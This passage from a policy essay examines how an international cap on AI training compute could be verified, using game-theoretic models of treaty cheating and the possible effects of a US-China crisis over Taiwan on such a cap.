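2. **Tamper-proof cameras.** They can send pictures abroad, but someone has to install them and check for tampering. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors civilian nuclear sites, already uses more than 1,400 cameras in this way.
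3. **Measurements of power, heat and network traffic.** Satellites can detect the heat of a large site and its power lines. Measuring the traffic between chips requires equipment inside the building.
4. **Controls built into the chips.** These could report on a chip's use or disable it from a distance, so they need inspectors least. They are also the least ready.
5. **Declarations by the operator.** No inspector is needed to receive them, but they are only as good as the operator's honesty.
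6. **Rerunning declared work.** Another computer repeats some of the declared work to see whether the results match. This catches false declarations, but a state could still hide work that it never declared.

None of these works well today unless someone has access to the building. Owners could probably get around the security features of current chips, so the drafters think inspectors must be there continuously or the chips must be switched off. They cite an estimate that chip controls able to withstand a capable government would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions might be possible within months. Astral Codex Ten expects the monitoring technology for Plan A to take one or two years. Friedman is more pessimistic, noting that by the project's own assessment, much of the core work has not started or is behind schedule.

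Inspectors could also impose physical restrictions that would last for a while after they left. With the algorithms of 2025, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one. If inspectors replaced the cables with slow ones, the data centre could still run models for customers but could not easily train a large one. The host could put the fast cables back after the inspectors left, and satellites would not detect the change.

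Finding undeclared data centres depends less on inspectors. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts for the chips alone, and satellites can detect the power lines and heat. Sixteen need about 11 kilowatts and would fit in an ordinary building. To find smaller clusters, governments would rely on sales records, interviews with technicians, and whistleblowers, to whom the draft offers asylum. Unlike spies and defectors, many of the other sources require the host government's permission.

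Under the draft, owners must switch off their chips if monitoring can no longer show that they are in permitted use. Shutting down a large data centre might be easier to verify from abroad than how its chips are used, because a site that is off gives off little heat. But following the rule in a crisis would be very expensive. A government that expelled inspectors would also have to shut down AI services its economy relied on, and would be tempted to ignore the rule.

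The draft also gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive military and intelligence sites and relies more on automated monitoring there. Few governments would sign without this concession, but a government that meant to cheat would probably do so at these sites.

### Whether arms control fits AI

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, call it a "category error" to apply arms control's "count-and-cap" methods to AI. They see AI as a general-purpose technology that rests on a country's industrial base. The same model can write a legal brief, help with a phishing campaign and assist in designing proteins, and an inspector would see no change in what the country owns. They also think that neither computing time nor model weights, the numbers that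 make up a trained model, can be inspected or capped. They say the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument and that they edited it.

Their second objection is that China would cheat. They argue that American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. China would also benefit from slowing its rivals, since it is behind in the leading models and the hardware to run them. Dodge and Hochberg cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control. They want the United States to keep its lead by denying China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access, rather than through an agreement.

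The MIRI draft predates this article but addresses similar objections. It controls the making of new and more capable models, which takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. It leaves the use of finished models alone, so the brief, the phishing and the proteins would all fall outside the cap. This answers the first objection well as long as making better models requires large training runs. The drafters concede that this may be changing, because some recent models improve by using more computing power when they answer a question. In August 2025 they judged that running existing models would not do much to advance superintelligence. They also warned that monitoring would get harder the longer AI kept improving without an agreement, and models have improved a great deal since then.

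The drafters assume that each government will suspect the other of hiding chips, so they reject voluntary registration and want each country to run its own checks. Dodge and Hochberg exaggerate when they say that meaningful verification is almost impossible with an adversary. The INF case partly supports them, but American intelligence did find the 9M729 missile.

The export controls Dodge and Hochberg favor also depend on tracking chips, including those already sold. If governments cannot track chips for a treaty, they will struggle to do it for export controls, and Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe how restricted chips and cloud services reach Chinese buyers. They could reply that export controls tolerate leaks better, because a control that stops most chips still slows China down, whereas a treaty that only one side obeys could leave the other side ahead.

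The disagreement about China's motives may be harder to resolve than the one about counting. Plan A argues that China would accept a deal because it is losing the race and an enforced tie would suit it. Dodge and Hochberg see the same fact as a reason for Washington to refuse. Friedman notes that Plan A would give China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington is likely to find unacceptable, while a deal that kept the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree on equal numbers in the ABM Treaty because their nuclear forces were roughly comparable, whereas a compute cap would have to settle how much of its lead the United States gives up.

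## Why a crisis changes the gain from breaking a limit

A government that has signed a limit will usually keep to it only while it expects to gain more by doing so than by breaking it. Game theorists study such choices with repeated games, in which the same players face the same decision many times and can punish each other later for what they do now. A very simple repeated game is enough to show how a crisis can end a treaty even though neither government has changed its opinion of it.

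### Keeping the limit or cheating

Suppose Alder and Birch have kept to their limit of 100 launchers for some years. Birch gains from this every year because it saves money and need not fear a build-up by Alder. If it secretly built more launchers, it would gain even more until Alder noticed. The treaty would then collapse and both would race, which is worse for Birch than the limit. Because Birch cares more about this year than later ones, it gives that future loss less weight. It will keep to the limit if the extra gain from cheating is still smaller than the loss it expects after discovery.

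Each year, Birch gains C from keeping the limit, B from cheating that Alder has not yet detected, or D from racing. B is the largest of these gains and D the smallest. Alder detects cheating with probability p each year. The discount factor δ is the weight Birch gives to next year's gains compared with this year's. If δ is 0.7, a gain of 10 next year counts as 7 now. A government might discount the future because it could lose office or because it doubts that the treaty will last.

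Keeping the limit for good is worth C + δC + δ²C and so on, which adds up to:

C / (1 − δ)

A cheater gets B in the first year. After that it either races for good, with probability p, or is back where it started, still undetected. Cheating is therefore worth:

(B + δpD / (1 − δ)) / (1 − δ(1 − p))

Take an invented case with C = 3, D = 1 and δ = 0.7. Keeping the limit is worth 10. The value of cheating depends on the prize and the chance of detection:

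| Chance of detection each year | Cheating with a prize (B) of 5 | Cheating with a prize (B) of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.3 | 10.3 |
| 50% | 9.5 | 14.1 |
| 25% | 11.8 | 18.1 |

With a prize of 5, Birch keeps to the limit as long as Alder has at least a 43 per cent chance each year of catching it cheating. If Alder's inspectors have to leave and it has only a 25 per cent chance of catching Birch by satellite, Birch does better by cheating, even though it doesn't want the extra launchers any more than before. With a prize of 8, Birch cheats even if Alder is certain to find out, because it gets the prize for a full year first.

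The condition for keeping the limit can also be written as B − C ≤ δp(C − D) / (1 − δ). The left side is the extra gain from one year of cheating, and the right side is the future loss that Birch risks by cheating. A crisis can make this condition fail by raising B or D, or by lowering p, δ or C. Alder can also work out whether the condition holds for Birch. If Alder concludes that Birch now gains from cheating, it can no longer count on Birch's restraint, and the treaty is worth less to Alder too.

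### A case for each term

The **prize (B)** was large for Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) write that both Saddam Hussein and the United States expected weapons of mass destruction to shift the balance of power radically in Iraq's favour. Iraq had come close to a nuclear weapon before the war and still had the experts to try again. Russia's war in Ukraine raised Finland's prize for leaving the landmine ban.

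**Detection (p).** After the First World War, Allied supervisors inside Germany checked that it was keeping to the limits of the Treaty of Versailles. The British thought this worked, and as the supervisors withdrew in the 1920s, they worried that they would no longer be able to tell whether Germany was complying. Battleships needed no supervisors because they took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one before long. New START is a more recent example of a treaty that lost its inspections.

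**The future (δ).** When Putin suspended New START in February 2023, the treaty had less than three years left, as the Press Herald reported, and the parties could not extend it again. During the Crimean crisis of 2014, it had almost seven years left and could still be extended, so Russia had more to lose by shutting out inspectors. The short time left in 2023 was evidently not enough to make Russia abandon the limits themselves.

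**The value of the limit (C).** For Washington, this fell as China built missiles that neither the INF Treaty nor New START restricted.

**The value of racing (D).** In 2001 the Bush administration had little fear of a race with Russia, so leaving the ABM Treaty seemed to have little downside. Reagan, by contrast, probably showed restraint over SALT II partly because he thought the Soviet Union could add weapons faster than the United States.

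These cases fit the terms loosely. Most of the governments openly left or stopped inspections, whereas the game is about secret cheating, and no archive contains a figure for any of the five terms.

### The cost of being inspected

A state could make cheating easier to detect by letting inspectors in, but states seldom do. Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of secret cheating cannot be the whole explanation, because a state with nothing to hide could prove it by opening its territory. The trouble is that inspectors looking for banned weapons also see other things, such as how a base is laid out, how well it is defended and what else is stored there.

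Inspections must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use the information to attack or build up its forces than keep the agreement. If even the least intrusive inspections that deter cheating reveal too much, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman find that without this tradeoff, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

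That seems to contradict the invented case, in which Birch cheats for a prize of 8 although Alder is certain to catch it. The cases differ in timing. Birch gains for a year before Alder can respond, while Coe and Vaynman divide time into short periods, so with perfect inspections the other side learns of the arming as it begins. The cheater then does no better than if it had armed openly without a treaty, and both sides save money by having one. So how long a cheater can advance before the other side acts matters as much as whether the other side ever finds out.

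The INF Treaty negotiations show how governments can reduce the conflict between transparency and security. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, but it later concluded that it could not accept them itself because Soviet inspectors might learn about American stealth technology and radar. In the second round, negotiators limited the inspections and agreed to put a sensor at one missile factory. The sensor could detect banned missiles leaving the factory without revealing the design of the others. Coe and Vaynman see the same compromise in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which required close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

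Most of what inspectors might learn by accident is useful mainly in a conflict. The position of a base's air defences, for example, matters far more to a government that may attack the base next month than to one that never will. In the appendix to their paper, Coe and Vaynman show that a state without an agreement would refuse inspections even if everyone already knew it was arming, because secrecy protects its chances in a conflict. The risk of war does not change in their model. But if openness is harmful because it could weaken a state in a conflict, the expected harm should grow as conflict becomes more likely.

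Iraq is the clearest example. During the 1990s the United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The organisation that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspectors could hardly examine one without learning about the other. Iraq obstructed inspections almost only at sites linked to that organisation and at presidential palaces. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, so it was mostly protecting the regime. Putin objected to New START inspections on similar grounds, alleging that NATO specialists had equipped the drones Ukraine used against the bases that NATO now wanted to visit (CNN, 2023).

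Suppose that, in the invented case, inspectors make detection certain but lower Birch's payoff every year they are there, whether it cheats or not. With a prize of 5, Birch keeps to the limit until the reduction passes about 1.1 a year. At 1.2, keeping the limit is worth 6 and cheating 6.1. If Birch sends the inspectors home and Alder's satellites have a 25 per cent chance of detection, cheating is worth 11.8 and keeping the limit 10, so the limit fails with or without inspectors.

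The conflict could be severe for a compute cap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the AI industry has many secrets, from model weights and algorithms to users' data. An inspector checking what a data centre is training would be close to all of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends building AI data centres away from military installations and other data centres, so that monitoring them exposes less. The advice is sensible, but it has to be followed years before a crisis, when governments feel little need for it.

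### A pause with a clock

Plan A's five-year pause would test the same reasoning, because it would give each side time to cheat. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause of this kind between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their AI models but continue safety research, and Gan examines how long each would prefer this to racing.

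The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader's work. At first, learning from the leader supplies 81 per cent of its progress. This contribution shrinks as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to learn. Gan assumes that the follower would need 12 months, twice its original lag, to catch a leader that had stopped. He takes the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project.

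This catch-up time is the basis of the response window, the time the leader has to discover a secret breakout and act on it. The window shrinks during the pause even if nobody cheats. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips and double their computing power every six months. A follower that cheats in the second year starts from the same models as one that cheats on the first day, but it has far more hardware to improve them with.

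| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Value of cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.70 |

Gan assigns each country a value of 1.0 for racing from the start, 2.5 for cooperating before the cost of monitoring, 3.2 for a breakout that goes unanswered, and 0.6 for waiting while the other side advances. By month 24, both would therefore rather race than pay for enough monitoring. If the other side detects a breakout in time, it restarts its own programme and both are back in the race, so a country that cheats risks ending up with 1.0 for a chance at 3.2.

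At those values, a 32 per cent chance of detection within the window is enough to deter cheating. A shorter window requires more monitoring each month to reach the same chance, but neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. Gan measures monitoring by the average number of findings a month that inspectors would make if someone were cheating. Monitoring at a rate of one finding a month would cost each country 27, so the highest rate either would pay for is 1.5 / 27, or 0.056 findings a month. The lowest rate that deters cheating is 0.383 divided by the window in months, where 0.383 is the natural logarithm of (3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0).

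The two amounts are equal when the window is 6.89 months, and cooperation fails if the window is shorter. The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, about halfway through the 36-month pause in the example. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough and cooperation could last until month 31.8, after which too little of the pause remains for a breakout to succeed. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not start, because the window would have to be 13.8 months, which is longer than it is even on the first day.

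The exact dates deserve little weight, because Gan says that no evidence guides some of the input values and that the results depend on the inputs. If computing power doubled every three months, cooperation would end at month 10.9. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but were still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would be possible at the original cost of monitoring. Verified safety research by both sides could extend the agreement to month 25.5, because it makes cooperation more valuable.

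A more important doubt is whether the follower could keep its programme secret. In Gan's example, it restarts its entire normal research effort, with all its growing computing power, without the leader knowing. That would be hard to hide in data centres that foreign inspectors visit. The Plan A team expects a cheater to be able to hide only a tiny share of the existing chips. If that is right, the response window is much longer than in Gan's example. His example better describes a country that has shut inspectors out and turned its declared data centres back to training, as might happen in a crisis.

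### Three months without inspectors

Gan's model doesn't include crises, but its formula can give a rough estimate of their effect. If a confrontation keeps inspectors out for three months and the follower starts a secret programme on the day they leave, the leader loses three months of its response window. Gan already reduces the catch-up time by the delay between detecting a breakout and restarting research, so the three months can be subtracted in the same way.

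The catch-up time would then have to be at least 6.89 + 3 = 9.89 months. It falls to that level at about month 7.3, whereas cooperation could have lasted until month 18.9 without the crisis. If monitoring cost half as much, the crisis would move the last date for cooperation from month 31.8 to about month 21. At the original cost, a gap of more than 5.1 months would rule out cooperation from the first day. These numbers are only illustrative, because the crisis and the other values in the example are invented.

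The illustration is harsh in giving the leader no satellites or spies during the three months, but generous in assuming that the inspectors return and resume work as before, since New START's inspectors never came back.

The size of the margin also matters. Gan finds that both countries prefer the cheapest monitoring that deters cheating, because anything more is wasted in normal times. At the start of the pause, that level of monitoring has a 32 per cent chance of detecting a breakout over 12 months. If inspectors miss the first three of those months, the chance falls to 25 per cent, and a breakout is worth 2.65 on average, more than the 2.5 from cooperating. An agreement with only the minimum monitoring would therefore fail at the first such interruption, even in its first month.

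A crisis can also increase the gain from breaking a limit. In Gan's example, a follower that breaks out overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level of AI first once it restarts. The follower therefore benefits from breaking out only if a temporary lead is useful in itself. It may not be in a calm year, but a country that expects a war might value even a few months of better cyber weapons or military planning. If this raised the value of an unanswered breakout from 3.2 to 3.6 and changed nothing else, cooperation would again end at about month 7. A crisis that made strategic control more valuable in every outcome would harm cooperation less, because cooperating countries also keep a share of control. If the value of control rose enough to bring the value of an unanswered breakout to the same 3.6, cooperation would last until about month 16.

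Gan counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes, and says that the game leaves out the security cost described by Coe and Vaynman. That cost can be included by raising the cost of monitoring in the game. Twelve months into the pause, an increase of about a quarter would end cooperation, compared with about three quarters on the first day. The same alarm about foreign inspectors could therefore leave cooperation intact early in a pause but end it a year later.

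Designers could instead try to limit how far ahead a cheater can get. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of controls built into AI chips, considers two rival blocs that can cooperate or race. It warns that an agreement resting only on verification would be unstable and dangerous if the main states believed that sudden defection was plausible and advantageous. If the agreement made it hard for a defector to build a large lead, the defector would gain less and the agreement would be more stable. In the repeated game, this means keeping B small, so that the treaty can survive a period in which p is low.

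### Prestige, politics and fear

Both models assume that governments know the stakes and the odds, but real governments often do not. American officials took Iraq's refusal of inspections as evidence that it had weapons to hide, while some intelligence analysts suggested that Iraq might be worried about the regime's safety. Coe and Vaynman treat this misreading as part of the cause of the 2003 war, but their model cannot produce it, because both sides in the model know how much each has to fear from inspections. The models also leave out false alarms. Gan assumes that every finding is true, and Coe and Vaynman note that more frequent false alarms make an agreement harder to sustain, because a state that complies may still be punished. False alarms would probably be more common in a crisis, when analysts are looking for bad news.

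Prestige can make a state more or less willing to break a limit. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance of the international system. A treaty that only they could sign confirmed their status as the two leading powers. China might value a compute cap with the United States for the same reason, and stay in it through a quarrel that would otherwise lead it to leave. But Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty because it would not accept a smaller naval ratio than Britain and the United States, and a cap that preserved an American lead could offend Beijing in the same way.

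The models also treat each country as a single decision-maker, with no parliament, navy or election. Coe and Vaynman think domestic politics matters mainly because of the conflict they describe. They argue that if inspections could be intrusive enough, the other side's hawks would be satisfied. That fits some cases, but better inspections would not have satisfied Bush in 2001, because he objected to the ABM Treaty's limits, not Russian cheating. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, similarly argues that one has to ask why adversaries would negotiate at all before asking how to enforce an agreement.

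Fear of AI could hold a cap together, and the missile treaties have no close parallel to this. A government that secretly trained a more powerful model might lose control of it, whereas an extra missile does not threaten its owner. The repeated game reflects this fear only if racing is given a lower value. In the invented case, if racing were worth −1 a year instead of 1, Birch would keep to the limit even with a 25 per cent chance of detection, because cheating would be worth 9.3 and keeping the limit 10. Fear of losing control during the breakout would also lower B.

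Gan does include this fear. Of the 1.5 that each country gains by cooperating, 0.9 comes from a lower risk of catastrophe. But very strong fear can undermine the agreement, because deterrence depends on a threat to resume the race. In a version where an immediate race carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather let the follower go ahead than restart, so the threat is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and cooperation becomes possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28 per cent risk, the threat is credible from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that it fails almost at once. The two governments' level of fear would therefore matter as much as their number of chips, and inspectors cannot measure that fear.

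## How a Taiwan crisis could reach a compute cap

A crisis over Taiwan could damage a compute cap by disrupting the chip supply as well as by souring relations between Washington and Beijing. Taiwan makes nearly all the chips that a cap would count, whereas the wars in Georgia and Ukraine had little to do with the supply of the weapons that the treaties limited. No cap exists yet, so any claim about how one would fare is an inference from the treaty record, past quarrels over Taiwan and the way the chip industry works.

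### Where the talks stand

The first official US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, achieved little. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, that the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. There was no second round before President Biden left office.

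AI was on the agenda again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Singer thought the chances had improved because a leading Chinese laboratory had started testing models for extreme risks. The published results were mostly about trade. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", but the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* listed AI, Taiwan and export controls among the subjects left "outside the room".

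A dialogue on AI was planned next, for September, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, urged both governments to use it to discuss slowing AI development. It also mentioned a report that the discussion would not happen. On 8 September Bessent dismissed the idea of a pause, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." By then, Chinese state television had published two conditions for talks. The two sides should separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and Washington should first prove that its rules bind its own companies.

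The dialogue did take place, but as part of trade consultations in New York on 20 September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the discussion did not cover chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

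Xi met Trump at the White House four days later. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but the two governments agreed to set up the incident channel. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi said afterwards that both presidents wanted to make good use of the AI dialogue (PTI, *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties*, 2026). Trump was less enthusiastic, saying he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

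In November Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. At Shenzhen the presidents added the pledge to keep humans involved in military decisions, and they are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. So far the two sides have not agreed to count chips, limit training or admit inspectors.

Xi raised Taiwan at the same meetings. In Washington he asked the United States to handle the issue "with caution" to lay a foundation for strategic cooperation, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump*, 2026). In Shenzhen he asked it to avoid "major disruptions" to relations, and Trump said the United States does not support Taiwan independence, according to Xinhua (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Both Chinese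 accounts treat Taiwan as the issue on which the rest of the relationship depends, though neither makes the AI talks conditional on it.

### Exercises during the talks

In early November China massed more than 100 naval and coast guard vessels in the western Pacific, according to a senior Taiwanese security official quoted in *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (Lee and Blanchard, 2026). The official said that the ships had simulated attacks on Taiwan's cities and rehearsed a blockade, and that the deployment was larger than the last named exercise, in December 2025. China announced no exercise and called its aircraft carrier's voyage routine. Yang (2026) thinks the surge was probably several overlapping operations rather than one coordinated exercise, in *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't*, written for the Center for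 Strategic and International Studies.

Using figures from Taiwan's defence ministry, Connell (2026) counted 294 Chinese military flights near the island in November in *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update*. That was the most in any month of 2026 but 27 per cent fewer than in November 2025. China flew 49 of them on 2 November and averaged four a day during the week of the Shenzhen summit.

The surge did not disturb the AI talks. Bessent described the planned dialogue on 10 November, while many of the ships were still at sea, and the summit went ahead nine days later. China had no reason to interrupt talks over its own exercises. It broke off contacts in 2022 and 2024 in response to American support for Taiwan, but in November 2026 it had less to protest about. Connell notes that Washington notified no arms sale to Taiwan that month and that no allied warship passed through the strait.

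### Linkage

Beijing has often stopped unrelated cooperation to protest American support for Taiwan. This is the best-supported way a crisis could reach a cap.

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei on 2 and 3 August 2022. China held live-fire exercises around the island for about a week, and on 5 August its Foreign Ministry cancelled or suspended eight kinds of contact with the United States. In July 2024 China also broke off talks with the United States on nuclear arms control, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. The two sides had met only once for those talks, in November 2023.

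| What China stopped | When | What resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Climate talks | August 2022 | The two presidents agreed in November 2022 to resume them |
| Defence policy talks | August 2022 | January 2024 |
| Counter-narcotics cooperation | August 2022 | January 2024, with a new working group |
| Meetings on military safety at sea | August 2022 | April 2024 |
| Talks between regional military commanders | August 2022 | September 2024 |
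| Nuclear arms control talks | July 2024 | No formal round by early December 2026 |

The only nuclear talks Arms Control Today reports for 2026 were quiet meetings on the sidelines of other gatherings about American claims that China had resumed nuclear testing. The three-way dialogue announced in Shenzhen could restore a regular channel.

A week of exercises in 2022 interrupted defence policy talks between the two countries for 17 months and contact between their commanders for 25 months. Part of the delay came from a dispute over the Chinese balloon that American fighters shot down in February 2023. A pause that long could end a cap that depended on inspectors. In the example built on Gan's model, a gap of just over five months was enough to rule out cooperation.

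China has withdrawn cooperation on other security matters during disputes over Taiwan before. In 1992 it stopped attending talks among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council on arms sales to the Middle East, after Washington agreed to sell Taiwan 150 fighter aircraft. In February 1999, weeks after Macedonia recognised Taiwan, China vetoed the renewal of a UN force that monitored Macedonia's borders. It said the force had done its job, but few governments believed that was the real reason. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, would let China veto challenge inspections in any country, so during a dispute over Taiwan it could block inspections in countries that had no part in the dispute.

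China has also kept some channels open when it had a reason to. On 26 August 2022, three weeks after it cancelled the military talks, its regulators signed an agreement letting American inspectors examine the work of Chinese companies' auditors. The inspectors worked in Hong Kong that autumn, and in December the American regulator reported full access. Beijing had resisted such inspections for years, citing secrecy, but without them many Chinese companies would have had to leave American stock exchanges.

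Beijing did something similar after July 2024. That September it gave Washington advance notice of a long-range missile test over the Pacific. In November Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Both steps reduced the risk of an accidental war, and neither gave Washington much that Beijing wanted to withhold.

Unofficial talks fared best. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a dialogue on AI and security in October 2019. According to a prize-winning student essay, China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), it has since held twelve rounds. The two institutions published a joint glossary of AI terms on 30 August 2024, six weeks after China broke off the nuclear talks, and updated it in January 2026, a few weeks after the December exercise. The essay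 attributes this durability partly to funding from private foundations, which means neither government has to sponsor the dialogue. The talks could keep experts in touch during a crisis, but the participants cannot commit either government to anything, including keeping inspectors in data centres.

These cases suggest that Beijing stops the cooperation that Washington values more than it does and keeps the cooperation it needs. If so, whether a cap survived would depend on how much China wanted it. If China feared losing the AI race, it might keep the cap but still send home the American inspectors, whose presence mainly reassured Washington.

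This evidence is limited because almost everything China stopped was a meeting or a form of practical cooperation. It has never left or suspended an arms control treaty over Taiwan. China loses little by cancelling a meeting, whereas leaving a cap would also free the United States from it. Linking a cap to Taiwan therefore threatens its inspections and council meetings more than its limit on compute.

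### The chip supply

Taiwan's near-monopoly on advanced AI chips is unlikely to end soon. In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) reported that TSMC began making some of Nvidia's chips in Arizona in 2025 but still had to send them to Taiwan for packaging, the step that assembles the parts into a working unit. They doubted that the United States could become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030. Trade figures do not suggest much change since then. American imports from Taiwan recently overtook those from China for the first time in decades, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*.

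China depends on Taiwan less, mostly because American export controls have forced it to. The best Nvidia chip Chinese companies may buy is the H200, and Bessent said in November that they were ordering few of them while China built up its own chip industry (AsiaOne). He thought the Chinese industry was probably many years behind.

A blockade would therefore hurt the American side more. Suppose Alder has 10 million AI chips and receives 5 million a year from an island, while Birch has 2 million and makes 1 million a year at home. If trade continues, Alder keeps five times as many chips as Birch. If Birch blockades the island, the ratio falls:

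| | Alder's chips | Birch's chips | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 million | 2 million | 5 to 1 |
| After a one-year blockade | 10 million | 3 million | 3.3 to 1 |
| After a two-year blockade | 10 million | 4 million | 2.5 to 1 |

The figures are invented, and they ignore chip wear, which would hurt the side without new supplies. If a cap fixed each side's share of the world's chips, a blockade would upset the agreed balance without anyone breaking a rule. Alder's complaint would then be much like Russia's about the CFE Treaty, whose ceilings no longer matched the balance of forces.

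A halt in chip deliveries would do less damage to a cap on training runs. Both countries already have far more chips than they would need for a run above the MIRI draft's ceiling, so the halt would not stop either from cheating or force either to cheat. A long blockade would matter more under Plan A, which lets both countries' chip stocks grow in step.

No new chips would leave Taiwan, so inspectors would have fewer arrivals to track. But finished chips might pile up at the factories, outside any declared data centre, where they would be harder to count. Whoever ended up in control of the island would get them. In the example, three months' output is 1.25 million chips, more than Birch makes in a year. The pile would probably be smaller in practice, because the factories might not run for long. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy and stores only a week or two of natural gas. Inspectors would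 also still have to count the chips that China made at home, which would depend on China letting them in.

### Taiwan's status

A cap would need inspectors at Taiwan's chip factories, but China would not sign a treaty that treated Taiwan as a state. The MIRI draft would bind Taiwan the way nuclear safeguards do. Taiwan joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty before the UN gave its seat to Beijing in 1971, and then lost its membership in the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency still inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States, and lists the island as "Taiwan, China". The arrangement lasted through the crises of 1995–96 and 2022, which is strong evidence that inspectors can work in Taiwan while governments disagree about its status.

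Chip factories would be a harder case. Beijing had little interest in the workings of Taiwan's power stations, but TSMC's methods are among the most valuable industrial secrets in the world. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would run the council, and China would presumably want its own people among the inspectors. Taipei would have good reason to refuse them, especially in a crisis, when a Chinese inspector might also be gathering information for an attack.

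A crisis could also revive the question of who has the authority to report on Taiwan's chip factories. Beijing might insist that Taiwan, as a province of China, could report to foreigners only through the central government, or it might declare the chips there as its own. Washington could not accept either claim without seeming to accept Chinese rule over Taiwan. The same kind of argument damaged the CFE and Open Skies treaties after Russia recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia. But Beijing has tolerated the nuclear arrangement for more than fifty years, so it might not start such an argument unless it already wanted to be free of the cap.

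### Military demand and attacks

Governments at war usually want more of anything that might help them win, and both Washington and Beijing think AI could. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick write that China's armed forces have been building AI into autonomous weapons, planning and battlefield simulation. Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If Chinese hackers attacked American power grids during a blockade, the Pentagon could make a strong case for training a better model, even if that meant exceeding the cap.

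The temptation to break the cap may be weaker than it looks. The MIRI draft lets governments keep running existing models, so an army could continue to use the ones it had. Many military uses, such as recognising vehicles in drone footage, need only small models, which would probably fall below the threshold for approval. The temptation would be strongest for hacking and planning, where the largest models are likely to be best. A longer war would also increase it, because a large training run takes months to prepare.

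Fighting could also disrupt the supply of chips. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that American dependence on Taiwan gives China a reason to act before TSMC's foreign factories can replace those on the island. To exploit that dependence, China would only need to stop the Taiwanese plants from supplying the United States, not capture them. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also give reasons why Xi might hold back, including a weak economy, doubts about the army's readiness and the possibility that Beijing thinks the excitement about human-level AI is overblown.

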